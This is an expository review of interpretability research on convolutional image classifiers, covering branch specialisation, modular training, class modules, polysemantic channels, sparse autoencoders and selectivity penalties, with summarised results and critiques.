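InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, has some separation built in. Each of its later layers contains parallel branches with filters of different sizes, such as 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5. The branches within a layer have no connections to one another, but the layer joins their outputs and passes them all to every branch of the next layer. In 2021, Voss and colleagues described how such branches come to specialise in certain kinds of feature.

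In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) re-examined five of these layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Many of their channels are polysemantic, so he trained sparse autoencoders to separate the patterns each channel responds to. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as its layer had channels, with 32 features active at a time. He then measured how much of each feature came from each branch.

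In mixed4a, the 5 × 5 branch specialised in complex geometric shapes. The 5 × 5 branches in later layers specialised in animals, from animals facing left or right in mixed4b to particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. A 1 × 1 branch in mixed4d specialised in colour. Bozoukov also traced a chain of animal features through the 5 × 5 branches of three successive layers. Nothing in the architecture forces these branches to work together, so the chain is some evidence of a larger structure.

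The strength of the specialisation is hard to judge. In mixed4d, the 5 × 5 branch accounted for 0.4 to 0.6 of the norm of typical animal features. The branch has 64 of the layer's 528 channels, so if Bozoukov used the ordinary norm (the square root of the sum of squares), a feature spread evenly over the layer would already get $\sqrt{64/528} = 0.35$. He also gives examples of the pattern, not a full catalogue of features, and did not switch branches off. If the branch is a module, it is one for animals in general, which make up almost 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

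### Training a network to have modules

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured how modular an ordinary network is and then trained networks to be more so. For a layer with weights $W_{ij}$, their measure is the share of squared weight that stays within clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

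With two clusters, random weights would put half of the squared weight within clusters. The best clustering found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network raised that share to only about 0.6, so roughly 40% of the squared weight ran between the clusters.

To train a modular network, they subtract a multiple of $C$ from the usual classification error, which rewards the network for keeping its weights within clusters. They divide the layer into equal blocks before training rather than searching for natural clusters, and the network learns to use the blocks separately.

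Golechha and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters that was more than 95% accurate on every class. They then ran it with only one cluster switched on, and again with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third learned to recognise ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. The researchers suggest this is because ships, aeroplanes and birds all have a pointed front.

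This shows that a network can be modular and still accurate, but not that ordinary training produces modules. The researchers chose the boundaries, and ten classes had to fit into four clusters. The accuracies of single clusters also don't account for false alarms, so the drop in accuracy when a cluster is switched off is better evidence.

Other training methods have had less success with convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues strengthened the initial weights within randomly chosen groups and weakened those between groups. This made fully connected networks much more clusterable with no loss of accuracy but had little lasting effect on convolutional ones.

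### Cutting a classifier into class modules

Software engineers want to reuse or replace one class without retraining the whole network. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, divided trained ResNets into one module per class, each of which decides whether an image belongs to that class. To make a cat module, they ran the training pictures of cats through the network and switched off every position in every channel where the output was never above zero. They switched off positions rather than deleting weights because a filter uses the same weights at every position, so deleting one would affect the whole channel.

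A network reduced in this way cannot reject other animals, so Pan and Rajan also use a limited number of pictures from other classes to decide what to keep. They then convert the output to a yes-or-no answer. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, the modules together were on average 1.77% less accurate than the original networks.

High accuracy doesn't show that the network already contained the modules, because switching off a position that is always zero for cat pictures can't change the network's output on them. Any position that is active for both cats and dogs goes into both modules. In the five-channel network, all five channels are active for the cat picture and only channel 5 is inactive for dogs, so the cat module would contain the whole network and the dog module would contain four fifths of it. Together they would classify both animals correctly, but they would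 fail the overlap test.

Combining modules from the same dataset raised accuracy by 2.5%, while combining modules from different datasets lowered it by 7.63%. Pan and Rajan explain that modules from different datasets weren't trained to distinguish each other's classes. A module for one class therefore also depends on the other classes in its training data.

Later methods search for modules more actively. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) presents two. CNNSplitter uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate modules and keeps the best, and GradSplitter uses gradients. Both can produce smaller working modules that engineers can combine into new or more accurate classifiers. But optimising for a good cat classifier may select channels that never worked as a unit in the original network. To show that the module already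 existed, a researcher would have to remove the same channels from the original network and check that accuracy fell only for cats.

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong et al., 2026) criticises this line of work for relying on test accuracy. Most test images are easy, so a set of modules can match the original network on them and still behave differently near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image changes the predicted class. If 5% of images lie near the boundary and the modules disagree with the network only on 30% of those, overall agreement is still 98.5%.

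Their definition therefore requires the modules, taken together, to agree with the original network on nearly all inputs near its boundary. Any two modules must also overlap by less than a set amount, and each must be substantially smaller than the whole network. Without these limits, ten copies of the network would count as ten modules.

Lee and colleagues tested convolutional networks, vision transformers and language transformers. They looked for disagreements by searching for inputs whose two highest class scores were almost equal. The language models mostly met the definition when divided, but the vision models often did not. They suggest that many visual tasks are inherently hard to decompose. A failure could also mean that their method missed a better way to divide the network, since no search can try every division.

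## Channels that carry information about many classes

Image classifiers may be hard to split into class modules partly because many of their channels respond to several unrelated patterns. In one ResNet-50, channel 1660 of the penultimate layer responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Researchers call such channels polysemantic. A channel that detects fur is not polysemantic, because fur is a single pattern that many classes share.

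*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), the source of the clock and cauliflower channel, gives two possible causes of such channels. A network may represent each pattern by a mixture of channels, so that every channel carries pieces of several patterns. Or it may represent more patterns than it has channels, which forces the patterns to overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes it as a hypothesis. Researchers call these patterns "features", and each feature has a direction, which is a fixed mixture of channels.

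### Three features in two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels but has to represent fur, wheels and feathers. Fur activates channel 1, wheels activate channel 2, and feathers activate both, at 0.6 and 0.8. To compute a feature's strength, the next layer multiplies each channel's activation by the feature's value for that channel and adds the products.

| Image shows | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Fur score | Wheel score | Feather score |
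|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feathers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

When an image shows only one of the features, that feature gets the highest score. When fur and wheels appear together, feathers get the highest score even though the image contains none. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur in the same image. Hesse and colleagues give the example of a beak and a car mirror.

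If the class "sparrow" depends only on feathers, it uses one feature out of three but needs both channels. Without channel 1, a picture of feathers scores 0.8 for wheel and 0.64 for feather. Without channel 2, it scores highest for fur. This code is sparse by a count of features but distributed by a count of channels.

Wider layers have much more room. Two random directions in a layer of 2,048 channels typically overlap by about 0.02 (the sum of products, as in the table), compared with 0.8 for wheels and feathers. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, extend a classical condition for when overlapping features stay distinguishable. If at most $K$ features are active at once, there is only one way to decompose the activations as long as

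$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions. (Their version adjusts the overlap to the network's own activations.) The limit is 1/3 for two active features and about 0.05 for ten. The two-channel layer, with an overlap of 0.8, meets the condition only for one feature at a time. Its activations for fur and wheels, 1 and 1, could equally come from feathers at 1.25 and fur at 0.25.

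In the last layer, every class is sparse in at least one set of directions, because the weights for a class form a direction and the class score depends only on the activation along it. An ImageNet ResNet-18 has 1,000 such directions in a 512-channel space, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. A more informative test is whether directions found without using the class weights also line up with classes. The rotation test of Zhou and colleagues showed that random directions do worse than channels, but other directions might do better.

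### Tracing a channel back to the image

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, looked at what single channels contain by turning each one back into a picture. The method has three steps:

1. Run an image through a frozen network and keep the activations of one channel, with all others in its layer set to zero.
2. Send these activations backwards to the pixels, using the derivatives of the layers in between. Without further correction, the result shows which changes to the pixels would increase the channel's squared activations.
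3. At each boundary between stages of the network, and again at the pixels, subtract the signal's mean, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned offset.

The corrections are necessary because layers that reduce resolution leave gaps when they run in reverse, which can produce grid-like artefacts. Training adjusts only the scales and offsets. It aims to make the channel pictures $V_k$ add up to the original image:

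$$\hat X = \sum_k E_k V_k,$$

where $E_k$ is channel $k$'s share of the layer's total activation. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the reconstructions scored 0.417 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. Uncorrected reconstructions scored 0.048.

Shu applied the method to ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Base. In the deepest layer, the picture from a single channel typically showed the whole scene, including the object, its surroundings and their layout. Even weakly active channels did this. The pictures differed in texture, colour and how strongly they emphasised each region. Shu calls this organisation "holographic" and writes each picture as

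$$V_k = C_k B + \delta_k,$$

where $B$ is the scene that all the pictures share, $C_k$ is its strength in channel $k$, and $\delta_k$ is what is particular to that channel. The shared part accounted for 77% of the pictures' energy (their summed squared pixel values) in ConvNeXt-Base on bird photographs, and 96% in ResNet-50 on photographs of pets. In scrambled or random versions of the pictures, the largest common component accounted for at most 20%.

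To see what a class uses, Shu added the channel pictures with the class weights $w_{ck}$ in place of the activation shares:

$$\sum_k w_{ck}V_k = B\sum_k w_{ck}C_k + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\delta_k.$$

If the positive and negative weights balance, the shared scene cancels and only the differences between channels remain, an effect Shu calls destructive interference. Suppose two channel pictures each contain 10 units of the scene, and the bird adds 2 units to one and subtracts 1 from the other. With weights of 1 and −1, the scene cancels and 3 units of bird remain.

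Measurements in ConvNeXt-Base fit this account. When Shu added only the channels with positive weights, 42.5% of the energy fell on the bird, and the share was the same for only the channels with negative weights. With all channels, it rose to 72.2%. Objects cover roughly 40% to 55% of these images, so neither half alone was noticeably focused on the bird. If the account is right, a list of the channels with the largest positive weights omits half of what makes the evidence specific to the class. The account may not extend beyond convolutional networks, since Shu found no such gain in a vision transformer.

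### Does the method add the shared scene?

The shared scene might come from the reconstruction method instead of the channels. Every picture passes backwards through the same corrections and the same earlier layers, whose derivatives depend on the edges and textures of that image. Each training step also samples only eight channels, which probably favours corrections that make a few channel pictures resemble the full image.

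Shu's controls address only part of this objection. The scrambled pictures show that the channel pictures have something in common, but not where it came from. With untrained corrections, the energy was spread over the image almost as widely as with trained ones, but structural similarity on the bird photographs fell from 0.378 to 0.014. The pictures therefore resemble the scene only after training that rewards them for doing so.

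Another control suggests that the channel pictures don't have to cover the whole scene. When Shu added a weak penalty for spreading energy over the image, the pictures became more localised, and structural similarity on the birds rose to 0.472. Repeating the experiment on a network with random weights would help to show where the whole scenes come from. If that network's channel pictures also showed whole scenes, the backward pass would be the likely source.

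The cancellation isn't independent evidence either, because balanced class weights would also cancel anything the method adds equally to every picture. The remainder is harder to explain as an artefact. It is concentrated on the bird, which suggests that the differences between channels contain information about the object, whatever the source of the shared part.

### Removing channels for one cat breed

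Shu also tested the channels by removing them, which doesn't require the pictures to be faithful. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman, a long-haired cat, and ranked all channels by the share of each channel's picture energy that fell on the tail. Shu then used this ranking to remove channels on every Birman test image, without retraining the classifier. The table gives the average probability that the network assigned to "Birman".

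| Channels removed | Most tail-focused first | Random order | Least tail-focused first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking carries some information, since it came from one photograph and worked on others. This doesn't show that the top channels detect tails, because Shu tested only the tail of one breed and did not compare it with other regions, such as the ears or the background.

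With 70% of the channels removed in random order, the original classifier still gave "Birman" a probability of 0.83, so most of its evidence for that class can't depend on a few irreplaceable channels. However, the test used only pictures of Birmans, so it can't rule out that the reduced network also became more likely to call other cats Birmans.

### What a few random channels reveal

If many channels carry information about each class, a small random sample of channels should be enough to tell the classes apart. Shu tested this while developing a way to choose channels for compressed networks. The method first picks the channel whose average activation varies most across images, then repeatedly adds the channel with the most variation that can't be predicted from those already chosen. Shu trained a new linear probe on each set of channels.

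On CIFAR-100, the probe on all 1,024 last-layer channels of ConvNeXt-Base was 88.23% accurate. With 90% of the channels dropped, accuracy was still 87.50%. Random channels did equally well, so the selection method contributed little to this result. The next table gives the results for random channels in all four networks.

| Network | All channels | Random 10% | Random 2% | Number of channels in 2% |
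|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.2% | 87.5% | 80.7% | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 41 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 59.6% | 21 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 11 |

These figures rule out a code in which each channel carries information about only one class. Under such a code, 21 random channels would cover about 19 of the 100 classes on average, and a probe could be right only about 20% of the time. The probe on ConvNeXt-Base was right four times as often, so the model's channels must each help to distinguish many classes.

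Information is spread across channels more evenly for some tasks than for others. A probe using 41 random channels of ResNet-50 told dog breeds apart with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for 41 channels chosen by Shu's method and 89.3% for the whole layer. Small differences between similar classes may depend on a smaller set of channels.

As with any probe, these results don't show what the network itself uses. A frozen classifier can fail badly with so few channels, as VGG-16 did in the work of Bau and colleagues. Shu's account suggests one reason a new probe can do better. Removing channels can upset the balance between positive and negative weights, and a new probe can restore it with weights fitted to the remaining channels.

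Another objection is that the networks, which Shu describes as pretrained on ImageNet, learned their channels from other data. A channel that the network uses only for tabby cats might still respond weakly to leopards and foxes, and a probe could use those weak responses to sort CIFAR-100 images. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting that random subsets also work on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same 1,000 classes their networks were trained on.

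Nanda and colleagues, however, found much less redundancy on CIFAR-100. Their ImageNet ResNet-50 needed about half of its channels to keep 90% of its accuracy, whereas Shu's lost less than one point of accuracy when it kept only a tenth. Shu labels CIFAR-100 "in-distribution", so Shu's networks may have had further training on it. That could explain the difference, because a network trained to separate 100 classes needs only about 100 independent directions in its last layer. The 87.5% figure may therefore not be typical of networks applied to unfamiliar classes.

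A random subset of channels can perform well even without superposition. Shu estimates that the 1,024 channels of ConvNeXt-Base vary along only about 123 effective directions, so many channels must repeat information found in others. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that a random subset of more than about 20% of a layer did as well as the same number of principal components, the mixtures of channels that capture the most variation. These results suggest that a layer has fewer strong directions than channels. The same layer could still have superposition, meaning more features than channels, if many rare features add little to the total variation.

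### Splitting a polysemantic channel

Even if a channel serves several classes, the connections leading into it may be more specific to individual classes. Hesse and colleagues used this idea to divide channels in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. They first looked for channels that supply a substantial part of the score for at least two classes. For each class, they then measured how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to the selected channel. If these contributions are similar for two classes, the channel probably detects something the classes share, such as fur. If their cosine similarity is below 0.5, the method treats the channel as polysemantic. In one such channel, the similarity between clocks and cauliflowers was 0.47, just below the threshold.

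To split it, they divided its incoming weights into those that matter mainly for clocks, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. Before ReLU, the original output is then

$$a = (a_{\text{clock}} + a_{\text{rest}}) + (a_{\text{cauliflower}} + a_{\text{rest}}) - a_{\text{rest}}.$$

The two brackets are the new channels, and the last term corrects for counting the rest twice. The network's predictions stay the same.

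Across all the split channels, the new channel for a class averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation on new images of that class, and −9% or −21% on images of the other class. The clock and cauliflower responses therefore came largely from different connections, which agrees with Hamblin and colleagues' terrier and cylinder example. But the method uses class labels to decide where to cut and splits each channel between only two classes, so it doesn't show how many patterns a channel contains.

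In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels. They take the image positions that excite a unit most, group them by which units in the previous layer caused the response, and create one subunit for each group. The subunits again add up exactly to the original unit. Most of their tests used the vision transformer DINOv2, where they scored each unit by how similar its most exciting images are to one another. The average score rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits, while classification accuracy remained at 84.3%.

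Splitting every channel still wouldn't produce one unit per class. Bağcı and colleagues split each unit separately, so subunits of different units can represent the same concept. A class that depended on 40 channels before the split could depend on 40 more selective subunits afterwards.

### Sparse autoencoders as a replacement for channels

Sparse autoencoders replace all of a layer's channels with a new set of features. There are usually many more features than channels, but only a few are active for any one image.

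Autoencoder features can reveal patterns that no single channel represents. InceptionV1 has a family of channels that detect curves, each at a different orientation, but some orientations have no channel. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports autoencoder features that match the known detectors and others that detect curves at several of the missing orientations.

A longer list of features may not be a more accurate one. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined these curves with a method that can assign a small group of directions to one feature. A single group covered every orientation and represented the angle by its position within the group, while channels and ordinary autoencoder features both split the continuous range of angles into pieces. An autoencoder could split a class in the same way. If it finds separate features for cats facing left and cats facing right,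 the number of features per class partly reflects how the autoencoder divides the class.

Feature quality also varies greatly between autoencoder designs. On DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues found that the best autoencoder scored 56.9 for coherence, while a basic one scored 19.3 and a JumpReLU one scored 22.6, both well below the original units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (November 2026) favours a close relative of JumpReLU, which gave the most accurate reconstructions and the most distinguishable features in eight tests. Those tests used language models and image generators, and did not measure coherence between images or class specificity. There is not yet good reason to assume that the best design in one setting is also the best for an image classifier.

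### Are the features more class-specific than channels?

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports an average class selectivity index of about 0.7 for channels in the last stage of three ResNets, which is a fairly high baseline for any replacement to beat. A channel with that index responds 5.7 times as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the other classes on average. The average index is about 0.4 one stage earlier and between 0.2 and 0.3 before that, so features have more room to improve on channels in the middle of a network.

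The clearest class-specific features in a convolutional network come from an easy case, a ResNet-18 that Vegard Flovik fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of object. For *SALVE*, he trained a sparse autoencoder on the network's 512 pooled channels and found one dominant feature for each class. Weakening the connections tied to the "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to almost zero, with little effect on other classes. The autoencoder learned different features from different random starting points, but the effect of the edit stayed the same.

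With ten classes and 512 channels, we would roughly expect each class to have its own direction. On CIFAR-100, classes shared more of the dominant features and the edits had more side effects. Even the ten classes shared some features. One responded to towers on both churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which the network could apparently recognise by other features.

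The removal result is also weaker evidence than it appears. Flovik compared it with an edit that lowers a class score using the activations from a single example image and no learned features. That edit suppressed churches just as selectively, so a class can be selectively suppressed whether or not it has a feature of its own. Flovik did not test whether the best single channel would have done as well.

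CODEC's modes matched classes better than single channels did, which is the most direct evidence that groups of channels can be more class-specific. But there were three times as many modes as channels, and the best of 6,000 candidates will tend to look better than the best of 2,000 even if the candidates are no better on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that wider autoencoders find more units that respond to a single concept. A fair test would give the autoencoder as many features as the layer has channels, choose the best feature and the best channel for each class on one set of photographs, and compare them on another.

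## Training networks so that channels serve single classes

Removing a channel from a trained network shows how much that network depends on it, but not whether the network would have been worse if the channel had never formed, because the other channels developed alongside it. To find that out, researchers have to change the training, for example by discouraging class-specific channels. Accuracy should then fall if these channels help the network, rise if they harm it, and hardly change if they are just a by-product.

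### A gate for every class and channel

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, encouraged class-specific channels in the last convolutional layer. They used a matrix of gates, $G$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pair of class and channel. A gate of 1 lets the channel's output through for images of that class, and a gate of 0 blocks it. Training alternates between two kinds of epoch:

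1. In a gated epoch, multiply every channel by its gate for the image's true class. Adjust the weights and the gates to reduce the classification error, with a penalty if the sum of all gates exceeds a limit $g$.
2. After each of these adjustments, rescale every channel's gates so that the largest is 1. Each channel then serves at least one class fully.
3. In an ungated epoch, let all channels through and train only the weights.

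Together, the two kinds of epoch aim to minimise

$$\mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1,\, g),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the classification error, $\hat y$ and $\hat y^{G}$ are the predictions without and with gates, and $d$ is zero until the sum of the gates passes the limit.

The sum can't be smaller than the number of channels, because each channel has at least one gate of 1. In the five-channel network, a limit of 5 would assign every channel to either cats or dogs, and a limit of 6 would let the two classes share one channel. Training determines which classes share channels and how many each class gets.

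Gated epochs alone would not make a channel class-specific. If channel 4 belongs to cats, its gate is closed for dogs, so it could respond to dogs without increasing the gated error. In an ungated epoch, the same response would raise the cat score on pictures of dogs, so training would suppress that response. The gates also reveal the label to the network, as Zhang and colleagues' class masks did, but Liang and colleagues ran all their accuracy tests without gates.

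| Network and images | Ordinary training | Gated training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.76% | 67.84% |
| ResNet-152, six animals from PASCAL VOC | 84.47% | 85.18% |

The two gains amount to only 23 of 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10 and 12 of 1,700 on the animals, where the researchers also froze more layers in the gated network than in the ordinary one. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet amounts to nearly 1,000 of 50,000 images, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of test images. This drop may be due more to the number of channels than to class-specificity itself. The gates in that network added up to about 820 for 1,000 classes, so the average class had less than one fully open channel.

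Gated training made channels more class-specific. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information between a channel's activation and its best-matching class rose by 43% on average. Across 20 gated networks, about six of the 64 channels typically served only one given class, for each of the ten classes, and about four were shared.

Liang and colleagues then removed every channel with a gate above 0.5 for aeroplanes, and the gated network could no longer recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of its channels most active for aeroplanes. This contrast may be exaggerated, because the channels were chosen by gate value in one network and by activation in the other. Melander and colleagues found that ranking channels by contribution is a better way to find the ones a class needs than ranking them by activation, so removing channels chosen that way might have stopped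 the ordinary network from recognising aeroplanes too.

In networks with fixed gates, the filters most active for different classes were only about half as correlated as in ordinary networks, which may explain why the gated network had no substitutes for the missing channels. This separation also made a single channel's activation map match the location of cats better, with an average overlap of 0.47 instead of 0.38. It made adversarial images slightly easier to detect, and for one common attack the detector's error rate fell from 4.1% to 3.3%.

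### Turning selectivity up and down

Gated training only pushes towards class-specific channels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, pushed in both directions by adding the selectivity index to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the channels' index averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting.

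The main network was a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With ordinary training it was 51.6% accurate and had an average index of 0.35. A channel with that index responds about twice as strongly to one class as to the others. Every penalty from $\alpha = -0.1$ to $-2.5$ improved accuracy, which peaked at 53.6% for $\alpha = -1$, where the average index was 0.22. At $\alpha = -3$ the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further.

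Reducing selectivity did not improve the networks trained on CIFAR-10, but most of it could be removed with little or no loss of accuracy. A ResNet-20 lost no accuracy when its average index fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 points when it fell by a factor of about 20. A network similar to VGG16 lost about half a point when its index fell to a fifth of its original value.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. For ResNet-18, even the weakest reward caused a significant drop, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was about 25%. At $\alpha = 0.7$, accuracy had already fallen, but most channels were still active for at least 80% of images. Leavitt and Morcos therefore ruled out the explanation that channels reached a high index by being inactive for almost every image.

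A network could also reduce the penalty by moving selectivity from single channels to mixtures of channels. Suppose one channel outputs 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and another outputs 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.2, but three times the first minus twice the second gives 5 for cats and 0 for dogs. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not merely moved from single channels to mixtures.

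The last two convolutional layers were an exception. Their best mixtures of channels stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, which makes sense because the network has to compute class scores from these layers. A network still seems to need selective mixtures near the output, even though it can do without selective individual channels there.

These results are consistent with the removal experiments. The AlexNet of Zhou and colleagues depended on its bed channel to recognise many bedrooms, but a network that never formed such a channel might recognise bedrooms just as well. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removal can't test this, since it takes a channel away from a network that learned to rely on it. Their own experiments measured accuracy over all classes together, so a few classes could have lost accuracy even when the average rose by 2 points.

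Leavitt and Morcos's results are harder to reconcile with those of Liang and colleagues, who made a ResNet-20 more class-specific on the same CIFAR-10 images without measurably reducing its accuracy. The results may differ partly because Liang and colleagues' gate acts only on the last convolutional layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos found similar effects when they applied their term only to the last three layers. The selectivity index also doesn't require every class to have channels, so a network could score well even if most of its channels favoured the same few classes. In gated training, a class without open channels would produce errors in every gated epoch.

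### The first epoch

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Ranadive and colleagues, uses timing to explain why networks learn so much selectivity if it is largely unnecessary. To test whether the early peak in selectivity matters, they applied Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity penalty, at a strength of −20, to the early and middle layers of ResNet-50s and varied when the penalty began.

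Networks trained with the penalty from the start were significantly less accurate than ordinary ones. Accuracy was almost unaffected when the penalty began at epoch 5. Starting it at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 had little effect on accuracy either, so only the first epoch seems critical. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs brought no improvement.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Leavitt and Morcos usually applied their penalty throughout training, and strengths well below 20 harmed some networks. Some of that harm probably came from the first epoch, when selectivity is useful, rather than from the lack of selectivity in the finished network. Ranadive and colleagues also did not penalize the last group of layers, which may be another reason their networks tolerated such a strong penalty. That group remained selective throughout training, and removing its most selective channels did more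 damage than removing random ones. In the earlier groups, removing random channels did more damage, even during the first epochs.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early selectivity provides a crude shortcut. At the start of training, the early and late layers have very similar activations and the network behaves almost linearly, so later layers could pass on class information from the early layers. As the network becomes less linear, it learns better solutions, and the selective channels in early layers lose most of their importance.

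The timing result is solid, but this explanation is speculative. Networks are generally sensitive to disturbances early in training, and a penalty this strong may disrupt learning in ways unrelated to class selectivity. An equally strong penalty on some other property of the channels would be a useful control. Early selectivity is also not strictly necessary, since the networks slowly recovered over 20 or more further epochs when the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few.

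### Dropout, batch normalisation and sparse weights

Common training methods, though chosen for other reasons, also change how class-specific the channels are. Two of the most widely used are dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images. Zhou and colleagues added each to their AlexNet for scenes and repeated the removal test.

With batch normalisation in all five convolutional layers, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but removing a single channel did less damage to the worst-affected class. Dropout had a stronger effect. When training switched off a random half of the channels in conv5, removing any one channel from that layer did less damage to the worst-affected class, and overall accuracy fell by 2 points. Removing channels from the layer before, conv4, did more damage than it had without dropout, so some of the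 class-specific processing may have moved there.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that both methods spread class information over more channels. Removing a single channel could also hurt performance less because each channel has acquired duplicates. Duplicates alone don't explain why dropout also reduced the number of conv5 channels that matched a recognisable visual concept.

Csordás and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their networks depended more on class-specific weights after training with dropout. Both results could hold if the networks contain duplicates, because a mask that removes all the weights serving a class also removes the duplicates.

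Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Sparse Networks from Scratch*, found that sparse weights made channels less specialised, even though each channel drew on fewer inputs. They kept most weights at zero throughout training, and after each epoch they removed the smallest remaining weights and added new ones where these seemed most likely to reduce the error. To measure specialisation, they calculated what share of each channel's total activation came from each class and took the largest share. In CIFAR-10, this score ranges from 0.1 for a channel that responds equally to all ten classes to 1 for a channel that responds to only one.

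They compared sparse and dense versions of an AlexNet, a VGG16 and a wide ResNet, giving the sparse versions just enough weights to match the accuracy of the dense ones. VGG16 needed only 5% of its weights. In all three networks, channels were less class-specific in the sparse version, and the difference grew with depth. The evidence was strong for VGG16 and the wide ResNet but weaker for AlexNet (p = 0.035).

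These tests show that there is a difference, but not that it is large, and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer later moved the analysis to an appendix and stopped treating it as a main result. A plausible cause of the difference is that their method leaves many channels with no weights, so each remaining channel would have to serve more classes. Whatever the cause, a network with few connections can't be assumed to have few channels per class.

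### Five features per class

Recent classifiers limit the number of channels per class directly. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) turns a ResNet-50 with 2,048 final channels into a classifier that uses only 50 of them, with exactly five for each class. Each class score is the unweighted sum of that class's five channels, with no bias.

The conversion begins with an ordinary dense network, trained with an extra term that encourages its features to respond to different parts of an image. An optimiser then chooses which features to keep and which classes to assign them to, by maximising

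$$\sum_{c,k} a_{ck}\, w_{ck}\, s_k \;-\; \sum_{k,l} r_{kl}\, s_k s_l \;+\; \sum_k b_k s_k.$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the classifier keeps feature $k$, and $w_{ck}$ is 1 if it assigns that feature to class $c$. The first sum favours features whose activation correlates with the class ($a_{ck}$), the second penalises pairs of similar features ($r_{kl}$), and the third favours features that respond to a small region of the image ($b_k$). No two classes may have the same five features. This constraint is easy to satisfy because there are more than two million ways to choose five features from 50. The researchers then train the network again with the assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to its classes.

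A successor, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), makes similar classes share four of their five features and lets features count only in favour of a class. The table compares both methods with the dense network and two alternatives on 200 bird species, 196 car models and ImageNet.

| Classifier, all based on ResNet-50 | Features per class | Features in total | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
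|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Sparse last layer on unchanged features | 5 | 807 to 1,627 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| PIP-Net | 11 to 12 | about 700 | 82.0% | 86.5% | not reported |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

Using five features per class therefore lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points in the best case. The true drop may be slightly larger, because QPM starts from a fully trained ImageNet network and then trains for another 40 epochs.

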